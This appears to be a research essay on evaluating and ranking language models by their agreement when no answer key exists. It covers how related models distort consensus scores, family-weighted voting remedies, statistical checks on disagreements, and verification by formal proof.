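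Consensus scoring also fails. With two copies of D added, D's answer gets at least three of the six votes on every question, so it always wins or ties. If a tie earns half a point, D scores 90% and A scores 64%.

The number of copies a weaker model needs to overtake a stronger one depends on the size of the pool and the gap between their accuracies. Before any copying, A's total agreement with the others exceeds D's by 0.45, which is the difference in their accuracies (0.3) times the summed accuracies of the other models (1.5). Each copy of D reduces that lead by 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. With 20 other models averaging 75%, the lead would be 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, and D would need ten copies to overtake A. In the same large pool, a 78% accurate model could overtake an 80% accurate one with a single copy.

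### Relatives in real pools

Many pools contain several sizes of one model family or several fine-tuned versions of one base model. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. They came from eight families, and five of them were from one family, Qwen2.5-VL. The correlation between two models' question-by-question scores averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 across families. Some questions are harder for every model, which probably accounts for part of both figures.

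Fine-tuned versions of a base model can be even closer. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) estimates the correlation between variants in 12 families of open models. The family averages range from 0.66 to 0.86, with a median of 0.71.

For example, suppose that D has variants that are also 60% accurate, and take 0.71 as the correlation between D's correctness and each variant's across questions. D and a variant are then both right on 53% of questions and both wrong on 33%. If they give the same wrong answer on four fifths of the questions they both get wrong, they agree on 79% of all questions. Adding two such variants to the four-model pool would be enough to lift D above A.

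Kim and colleagues studied a leaderboard of 349 open models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. The rate was 7.6 percentage points higher for pairs with the same base architecture and 6.6 points higher for pairs from the same company.

However, models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. On the other leaderboard Kim and colleagues studied, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Grouping the models by developer would have treated these two as independent.

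Two models could also be related without our knowing it if one was trained on the other's outputs. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep this kind of training from distorting their results. Their figures therefore don't measure how much it increases shared errors, and no one seems to have measured this directly.

Models with no known connection still share errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) had 38 recent models answer ten benchmarks five times each. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, corrected for wrong answers that models in general tend to choose, so that 0 means chance and 1 means the maximum. They also compared the models' writing on unrelated open-ended prompts by measuring how well a program could compress two texts together.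 The corrected rate averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for the least alike.

Similarity of meaning, measured with embeddings, made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 for the closest pairs and 0.139 for the most distant. Choosing models with distant embeddings to get a varied pool would probably not make their errors more independent.

### Do more capable models share more errors?

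Both Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. In the 349-model data, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 5 points more often than two average models, a smaller effect than that of a shared base architecture. On the 71-model leaderboard, the difference was 13.5 points.

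Errors that strong models share don't make their ranking against weak models less accurate. But each frontier model added to the pool could further lower the rank of a strong model that doesn't share those errors.

The trend may not hold for every developer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and scored how unusual each model's answers were among those of the other models. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more typical over successive releases, while several recent Claude models became less so. Parikh found no clear overall trend after separating small models from flagships. These questions have many valid answers, so the results don't show whether models share errors.

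### A ranking that barely changed

Parikh also tested how much a ranking depends on the pool by rescoring each model without the other models in its family. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.993 with the original. The largest changes were among the GPT models, which were the biggest family, with 16 members. GPT-5.6 Sol went from the 25th most unusual model to the 17th because its answers looked less common without the other GPT models in the pool.

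Smaller pools gave similar results at both ends of the ranking. When Parikh scored the models against one randomly chosen model per family, the three most unusual models and the most typical one, Claude Opus 4.5, kept their ranks in all 200 draws. Against random sets of 15 models, Opus 4.5 was still usually the most typical.

This is good evidence that a large, varied pool gives a stable ranking overall. But the biggest family made up only 15% of the models, compared with half of the pool in the example with two copies of D. Even with a correlation of 0.993, one model moved eight places. Because the questions had no single correct answer, the test can't show whether removing relatives would make a ranking by accuracy more correct.

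### One vote per group

The natural remedy is to give each group of near-identical models one vote. Nikolaou does this for trained classifiers, using average-linkage clustering to form the groups.

1. Each model starts as its own group.
2. The program finds the two groups whose members disagree least on average, and merges them.
3. It repeats this until no two groups have an average disagreement within 5%.
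4. Each group votes for the most common answer among its members.

The program uses the grouped votes only if at least one group contains a third or more of the models. Nikolaou proves that the resulting consensus can be wrong only where at least half of the groups are wrong, however many models each contains. In the example, D and its copies become one voter. If each group is also counted once in the average agreement, the scores and ranking go back to the original ones.

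On easy tests, the 5% threshold can merge models that different companies built from different data. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so if each is 98% accurate, they disagree on at most 4% of questions and the rule will merge them. If three such models answer a question correctly and two weaker, unmerged models share a wrong answer, the correct answer wins by three votes to two before merging and loses by two to one afterward.

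On hard tests, the threshold can miss related models. The variants of D described above disagree with D on 21% of questions, so they would keep their separate votes. Raising the threshold to 25% would merge them, but it would also merge any two models that are each at least 87.5% accurate. A group must also hold a third of the pool to be merged, so Bugaud's five Qwen2.5-VL models, which made up only 29%, would have kept all five votes even if they had been identical.

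Bugaud instead grouped models by their known families and gave each family one weighted vote. On one test, the best model was right and the ordinary weighted vote wrong on 2.5% of the questions. Family voting raised accuracy on those questions from 0% to 26%. But on the 48% of questions that the best model and the majority got right and at least one other model got wrong, it lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 90.2%, because weak families gained influence. The gains and losses roughly canceled out.

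A milder version divides each model's vote by its family's size raised to the power 0.4, so five equally weighted relatives have 2.6 votes in total. This correction, combined with extra weight for families with a strong member, improved accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three of Bugaud's tests. The extra weights came from labeled answers, so a ranking without a key could use only the correction for family size. The tests also measured the accuracy of the combined answers, not of a ranking.

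Leaving relatives out of a model's own score, as Parikh did, is simpler but doesn't remove the whole effect. With two copies of D added, D would score 48% against A, B and C, just below C's 49%, and the order would be correct. A third copy would lower C's score to 47.8% and put it last, because C would be compared mostly with D and its copies, while D would still be compared only with better models.

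### Could a developer raise a model's rank on purpose?

In principle, a developer could raise a model's rank by entering variants of it, since the variants would raise one another's scores as the copies of D do. No study seems to have tested this on a ranking based on agreement between answers. The closest evidence may be the experiment by Apartsin and Aperstein in which five judges with the same systematic error received all the weight and reversed the ranking.

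*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) studied leaderboards where people vote for the better of two responses. It found that including or excluding one model family could move other models by up to four places, and that deliberately adding copies of existing models could have a larger effect. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that developers can gain on such leaderboards by entering copies of their own models. Each copy receives its own random set of votes, so the developer has more chances of getting a high score by luck.

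That advantage would disappear with unlimited votes. In an agreement ranking, copies that give identical answers have no extra chance of a lucky score, but they raise one another's scores no matter how many questions there are. A remedy for the first problem may therefore not work for the second. Hays and colleagues ask each developer to rank its own models, and where the votes contradict that order, they give those models the lowest of their scores. This would not change the scores of the three copies of D, because all three have the same inflated score of 68.8%.

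*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes ratings designed so that exact copies have no effect. It reports that the ratings also changed only gradually when researchers added up to 1,000 near-copies of prompts that put one Gemini model at a disadvantage. The experiment duplicated prompts, not models, so it doesn't show how well the method would handle a developer's model variants.

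A developer could also train a model to give the most common answers. On the news articles in the test by de-Marcos and colleagues, a model that always matched the consensus would have ranked first with 87.4% accuracy, above Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was 91.3% accurate. No study seems to have tried this against an agreement ranking either.

Ordinary training can unintentionally have a similar effect. Parikh scored published checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, from successive stages of training. The share of its answers that matched the most common answer in the pool rose from 23% to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. Part of that increase may just reflect the model learning to answer in the requested form.

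Other scoring rules give less reason to copy the consensus. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps another model, called the expert, predict a third model's answer. If A_s is the answer under evaluation and A_t the one to predict, the score is

log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t).

An answer earns little credit for helping the expert predict something it already expected. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning no model can gain by answering dishonestly while the others are honest. If their beliefs differ, the result holds approximately when the pool of models is large and representative. The proof doesn't cover how many copies of a model a developer enters, and copies that share an unusual wrong answer could still help the expert predict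 one another's answers.

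## Can agreement reveal that one model is ahead of all others?

Suppose four of five models nearly always give the same answers, while the fifth often gives different ones. The fifth model may be ahead of the others or behind them, and the methods described so far are weakest at distinguishing these two cases. Greedy triplet ranking leaves the order of its top two models to chance, Smoothie put the best model first in only 60% of 350 test cases, and ranking search systems against a random key placed the best systems among the worst. Better weights or more questions would not solve the problem, because the answers alone don't contain the information needed.

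### One table of answers, two possible keys

Call the fifth model M. Suppose that all five models agree on 80 of 100 questions. On the other 20, the four give one answer and M gives another. Here are two answer keys that fit this pool:

| | Correct answer to the 80 questions | Correct answer to the 20 questions | M's accuracy | Accuracy of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First key | the shared answer | M's answer | 100% | 80% |
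| Second key | the shared answer | the other four's answer | 80% | 100% |

The models' answers are the same in both cases. A ranking method uses only those answers, so it must produce the same ranking whichever key is true. That ranking is wrong under at least one key, because M leads under the first and is last under the second. A method that breaks the tie at random is no more likely to put M first when M leads than when M is last.

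Many other answer keys also fit. If M is right on x of the 20 questions and the other four models are right on the rest, M leads by 2x − 20 percentage points, which ranges from −20 to +20.

The argument also covers confidence ratings, written explanations and models' verdicts on one another, as long as the models would produce the same ones under either key. *Multi-Agent Screening* gives the example of three AI reviewers that nominate 200 of 1,000 papers for human experts to read. The nominations would be the same whether the experts accepted none, 60% or all of the 200. The paper also explains why Dawid and Skene's method doesn't solve the problem. The method finds a hidden variable that accounts for the models' agreement, but it has to assume that this variable is the correct answer, and there is no way to test that assumption from the outputs.

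One of the two answer keys may be more likely than the other, but any good reason for thinking so has to come from outside the table.

Agreement can't confirm that one model is far ahead of another, but it can rule out a large lead. Two models are both right or both wrong whenever they give the same answer, so their accuracies cannot differ by more than their disagreement rate. If they agree on 97% of questions, one leads the other by at most three percentage points.

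### Assuming that errors are independent

Independent errors would settle the matter, but against M. Suppose that M is 90% accurate, that the other four are each 70% accurate, and that wrong answers to four-option questions spread evenly. When the four agree and M differs, there are two main possibilities:

- the four are right and M is wrong, with probability 0.7⁴ × 0.1/3 = 0.0080;
- M is right and the four all chose the same wrong answer, with probability 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00009.

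The odds are 89 to 1 against M, even though the calculation assumes M is the most accurate model. A method that assumes independence can identify a leader if some other models usually share its correct answers, but it will almost never choose the leader's answer when only the leader is right.

Unanimous answers are wrong far too often for the independence assumption to hold. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. These made up 55–59% of the questions on three tests, and the unanimous answers were wrong 13.4%, 17.7% and 22.3% of the time. If the eight answers were independent and each had a 70% chance of being right, only about one unanimous answer in two million would be wrong on four-option questions. The gap is enormous, although each set of eight answers seems to have come from a single model, so their errors probably coincide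 more than those of different models would.

### Assuming that easier questions predict harder ones

We could also check how M does on questions that someone can already grade. Doing badly would count against M, since a model that misses easy questions is probably also wrong when it disagrees with the others on hard ones. Doing well is weaker evidence because the other models may do equally well. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, all 15 models answered 95 of the 305 multiple-choice questions correctly, so we can't use those questions to tell which model is best.

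Skill does largely carry over between tasks. The Colombian researchers also gave the models 737 questions that required written answers, and the ranking on these had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the multiple-choice ranking. But Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.4 on multiple choice by 90.5% to 85.9%, while GPT-5.4 had the higher correctness score on the written answers, 0.451 to 0.447. That second difference is tiny, and the two tests differ in format as well as difficulty. The result supports using one test to predict the general order on another, but gives less support for predicting the winner.

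A record on easier questions also doesn't help identify the leading model when that model's advantage is of a new kind. For example, the only model that knows about a recent court ruling could have the same record on older law as its competitors.

### Waiting for later models to agree

If later models switch from the pool's answers to M's, it is reasonable to conclude that M was right, provided the later models are more accurate and arrive at those answers on their own. But they may also have come to share a mistake with M, or learned its answers from text that M produced.

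*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* shows that models can agree even when there is no correct answer. In the earlier comparison of singled-out sentences, agreement beyond chance was +0.040 between two human readers and +0.203 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies. When GPT-4o repeated the task, it agreed with itself only half as much as those two models agreed with each other (+0.101).

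The researchers then tested four models released after they had finished the analysis. The new models' median agreement with the leading models in the original group was +0.224, but none of them agreed with readers detectably more than another reader would. Anyone who took the new models' agreement as confirmation would have concluded that the earlier models had chosen the right sentences.

When later models adopt an answer that only one model gave at first, that convergence may mean more on factual questions. A direct test would be to collect such answers to old questions that have an answer key and count how many were correct. Even if most were, the confirmation would come too late to help anyone who has to choose a model now.

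### Asking models to predict one another's answers

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) addresses the same difficulty in human crowds. It constructs two yes/no questions that have opposite correct answers but identical votes and confidence. In both, two thirds of people vote yes with confidence 2/3, and the rest vote no with confidence 5/6. No rule that uses only votes and confidence can be right on both questions.

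They break the tie by asking people to predict how others will vote, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted. One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose people know that 95% would vote "yes" if it were the capital and 67% if it were not, but they don't know which is true. Their predictions of the "yes" vote fall between those figures. The actual "yes" vote is 67%, which is lower than predicted, so the rule chooses "no". Over 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

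Ai and colleagues' version for language models, described earlier, infers the expected votes from past agreement. Asking the models to predict the votes instead would add information that a table of answers lacks, but it might not help in a small pool. If the four models in our example each predict that 95% will agree with them, and M predicts that 90% will agree with the four, the average prediction is 94%. The actual share is 80%, so M's answer is more popular than predicted and the rule selects it, whether or not it is correct. The rule works only if the predictions depend on the truth in the right way, and nobody can confirm that without checking some answers.

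### When graders disagree about good writing

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) reports that graders tended to agree less about the models they rated more highly, which might seem to show that disagreement is a sign of quality. In the study, 32 models each responded to 100 writing prompts, and three other models (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) graded every response from 1 to 10. Across the 32 models, a model's average grade had a Spearman correlation of −0.513 with how closely the three graders' scores for its responses correlated.

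This result concerns agreement between graders, not between the 32 models' answers. It doesn't show that better models give less typical answers, and low agreement with the pool is not evidence that a model is good.

Even as a finding about graders, this is limited because the grades that define quality come from the same three graders, with no human ratings to check them. The correlation may also partly reflect how much each model's responses vary. When a model's responses are all about equally good or all about equally bad, graders have few clear differences to agree on, so their scores should correlate less. Consistent with this, Llama-3.1-8B-Base had the lowest quality of the 32 models (1.22) and one of the two lowest levels of agreement (0.60), while DeepSeek-R1 had the highest quality (7.77) and a similar level of agreement (0.62).

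The three graders ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.98, but they could still share a mistake. In one case, Gemini and Claude gave 9.9 and 9.3 to a pitch for a tutoring company in China, although a 2021 policy had banned that kind of business. When the graders had to recall relevant knowledge first, Claude lowered its grade to 6.5, but Gemini again gave 9.9.

### Checking only the disagreements

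Knowing the correct answers to a few questions can show whether one model is ahead of all others, which no amount of agreement data can do. To compare two models, we need to check only the questions on which they disagree, because they score the same on the rest.

Let D be the share of questions on which the models disagree, which anyone can count without a key. Check a random sample of n of those questions. If the first model is right on w of them and the second on l, the estimated gap is

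D × (w − l)/n.

Suppose two models disagree on 15% of questions and reviewers check 40 of those. The first model is right on 30, the second is right on 6, and both are wrong on the other 4. The estimated gap in accuracy is 0.15 × (30 − 6)/40 = 0.09, or nine percentage points. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% margin of about 3.4 points either way.

Checking 40 questions drawn from the whole test would have been far less informative, because only about six would have been disagreements. The reviewers would have had to check about 267 questions to find 40 disagreements that way.

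The sign test shows whether chance could explain the result. It leaves out the 4 questions that both models got wrong and treats the other 36 as coin tosses. If the models were equally accurate, each of these questions would be equally likely to favor either one. The probability of a split of 30 to 6 or more in either direction would be

2 × Σ C(36, k)/2³⁶, with k running from 30 to 36,

which is about 0.00007. The first model is almost certainly more accurate than the second on this kind of question.

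The table shows how many wins the sign test requires for a probability below 5%. The test counts only questions that exactly one of the two models gets right.

| Questions that one model got right | Wins needed |
|---|---|
| 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 |
| 36 | 25 |
| 100 | 61 |

Checking six of these questions can be enough to show that one model is ahead if it wins all six. More are needed when the models are closer. If the better model wins only 55% of the questions, an 80% chance of detecting its advantage requires about 780.

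The Colombian researchers compared their models in pairs with McNemar's test, which is based on the same idea. Gemini led Claude Opus 4.5 by only 11 questions out of 305, but the lead was statistically significant. A lead that small can be significant only if there were at most 31 questions that just one of the two got right. The next three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2) were too close for the test to separate.

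To show that M leads the pool, we have to compare it with every other model. Each checked answer counts in all of these comparisons, so the work doesn't grow in proportion to the pool. But with 14 other models, there are 14 chances for M to look better by luck. A common remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by 14, which gives 0.36%. The p-value for a split of 30 to 6 is well below that.

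### What a careful check requires

The reviewers should not know which model gave which answer. They should also be able to reject both answers or the question itself, because questions that hardly any model gets right are often faulty or ambiguous, as in the Colombian test.

Existing answer keys need the same scrutiny. Liu examined six questions on which four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong against the key. In two cases, the models' answer was correct but formatted differently from the key's. In another, the models gave an energy per mole where the key gave it per gram. A fifth model that happened to answer per gram would have appeared to know something the others did not.

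Using another model as the reviewer can recreate the original problem, since graders tend to underrate models more accurate than themselves. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating each pair of grader and graded model against correct answers. If one of the four similar models in our example judged the 20 disputed questions by its own answers, it would mark M wrong every time.

### Choosing the most useful questions to check

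With many models, some disagreements are more informative than others. Select-LLM, the method of Durmazkeser and colleagues, chooses them one at a time.

1. Every model starts with the same probability of being the best.
2. For each unchecked question, the program calculates how similar the models' answers are, giving more weight to models with a higher probability of being best.
3. An annotator answers the question on which this weighted similarity is lowest.
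4. The program multiplies each model's probability by exp(s/τ), where s is the similarity between its answer and the annotator's, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller τ makes each answer count for more.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then picks the model with the highest probability.

A leading model with atypical outputs starts at no disadvantage. The pool's agreement helps determine which questions to check and the value of τ, but the annotator's answers determine the winner.

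CODA, the program introduced in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025), instead forms a first guess by grading every model against the pool's combined predictions, then revises it as people supply correct labels. On 26 classification tasks, it found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half of the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. Its early choices were considerably worse when the first guess did not use the combined predictions.

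On two tasks, CODA's total regret over the first 100 labels was 2.3 and 6.1 times that of checking questions at random. On the worse of these, it came to favor a model that gave the same answer to every question. Kay and colleagues attribute both failures to unbalanced categories combined with biased models. An atypical best model would cause a different problem, because CODA would give it a low initial rating that the labels would have to overcome. The consensus is a good starting point when the best model is fairly typical, but equal starting probabilities are safer for finding out whether an unusual model is best.

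A small set of labels can also help choose how to combine graders. Hossain and colleagues use one to decide between a plain majority vote and a method that discounts agreement between graders whose errors are correlated.

### When nobody can check the answers

If nobody can check any of the disagreements, we know only that the gap is no larger than the disagreement rate. In the example with 15% disagreement, the first model could be anywhere from 15 points ahead to 15 points behind.

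If reviewers can check only some of the sampled questions, the range is narrower but may still include zero. Suppose they settle 25 of the 40, with 18 wins for the first model, 4 for the second and 3 on which both are wrong. Either model could have won all of the other 15. The first model's net advantage is then between −1 and +29 questions, or a gap of −0.4 to +10.9 points, before allowing for sampling error. Ignoring the unsettled questions would give an estimate of 8.4 points, but only by assuming that they resemble the settled ones. They are probably harder, and a leader may differ most from the other models on the hardest questions.

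A partial remedy is to test whether a consensus changes in response to contrary evidence. *Unanimously Wrong* retrieved documents that argued against each unanimous answer and asked the question again. Depending on the test, 14.0–26.5% of wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3–5.5% of correct ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without giving it documents changed none of 746 answers.

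A change is evidence that the original answer was wrong, but it is far from conclusive. On the test where 13.4% of unanimous answers were wrong, these rates imply that 28–55% of the answers that changed were wrong. Most wrong answers didn't change, so a consensus that stays the same with the documents may still be wrong.

### Comparing a new model with older ones

How a model solves problems that people can already grade is another source of evidence. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether correct solutions to easy questions could predict performance on harder ones. It grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group as reference models for the next. A question counted as easy if the three best reference models all solved it. A judge model then compared the new models' solutions with those of the reference models, whose ability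 on the harder questions was already known.

The judge saw only correct solutions, so it couldn't rank models by how many questions they got right. The researchers used the reference models to convert the judge's preferences into predicted ability, then compared the predictions with actual results on the harder questions. The baseline gave every new model the reference models' average ability.

| Field | Mean squared error, baseline | Mean squared error, comparing solutions |
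|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Comparing solutions reduced the overall error by a factor of 5.3. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in mathematics or science. The error didn't grow as new models got further ahead of the best reference model, which is encouraging for identifying a leading model. The method also beat the baseline on all six closed models tested in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even with their reasoning hidden.

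The method failed on the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and were much better at mathematics than their predecessors. The average squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three other models from the same period. It underestimated each reasoning model by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the ability scale. Hiding their reasoning from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37.

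This method uses graded results from older models, so the two-keys argument doesn't apply to it. But it assumes that the link between how a model solves easy problems and how well it does on hard ones stays the same. That may be true of a leader that is simply a better version of earlier models, but it may not be true of one that works in a new way, such as the first reasoning models.

### Answers that come with a proof

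Some answers can be verified even if nobody could have produced them. One example is 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. If four models say that no such choice exists and M supplies one, a program can quickly check M's values against the conditions and determine whether M is right, regardless of how many models disagree.

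A proof can do the same for a general claim. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs a running time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers assumed it in proving many results about the difficulty of other problems. A pool of models asked about it in early 2026 would probably have favored it too, and consensus scoring would have counted "false" as an error.

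In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a computer-checked Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The algorithm's running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive constant c, where n is the number of variables. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input.

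Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on how many experts or models expected it, so it can show whether a model that disagrees with all the others is right. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, but that is usually much easier than finding the proof.

Proof can settle only some kinds of questions. It can't show which summary of an article is best or which forecast will come true. Each proof also settles only one question, so a model that proves a famous result may still be less accurate than its competitors on everything else.
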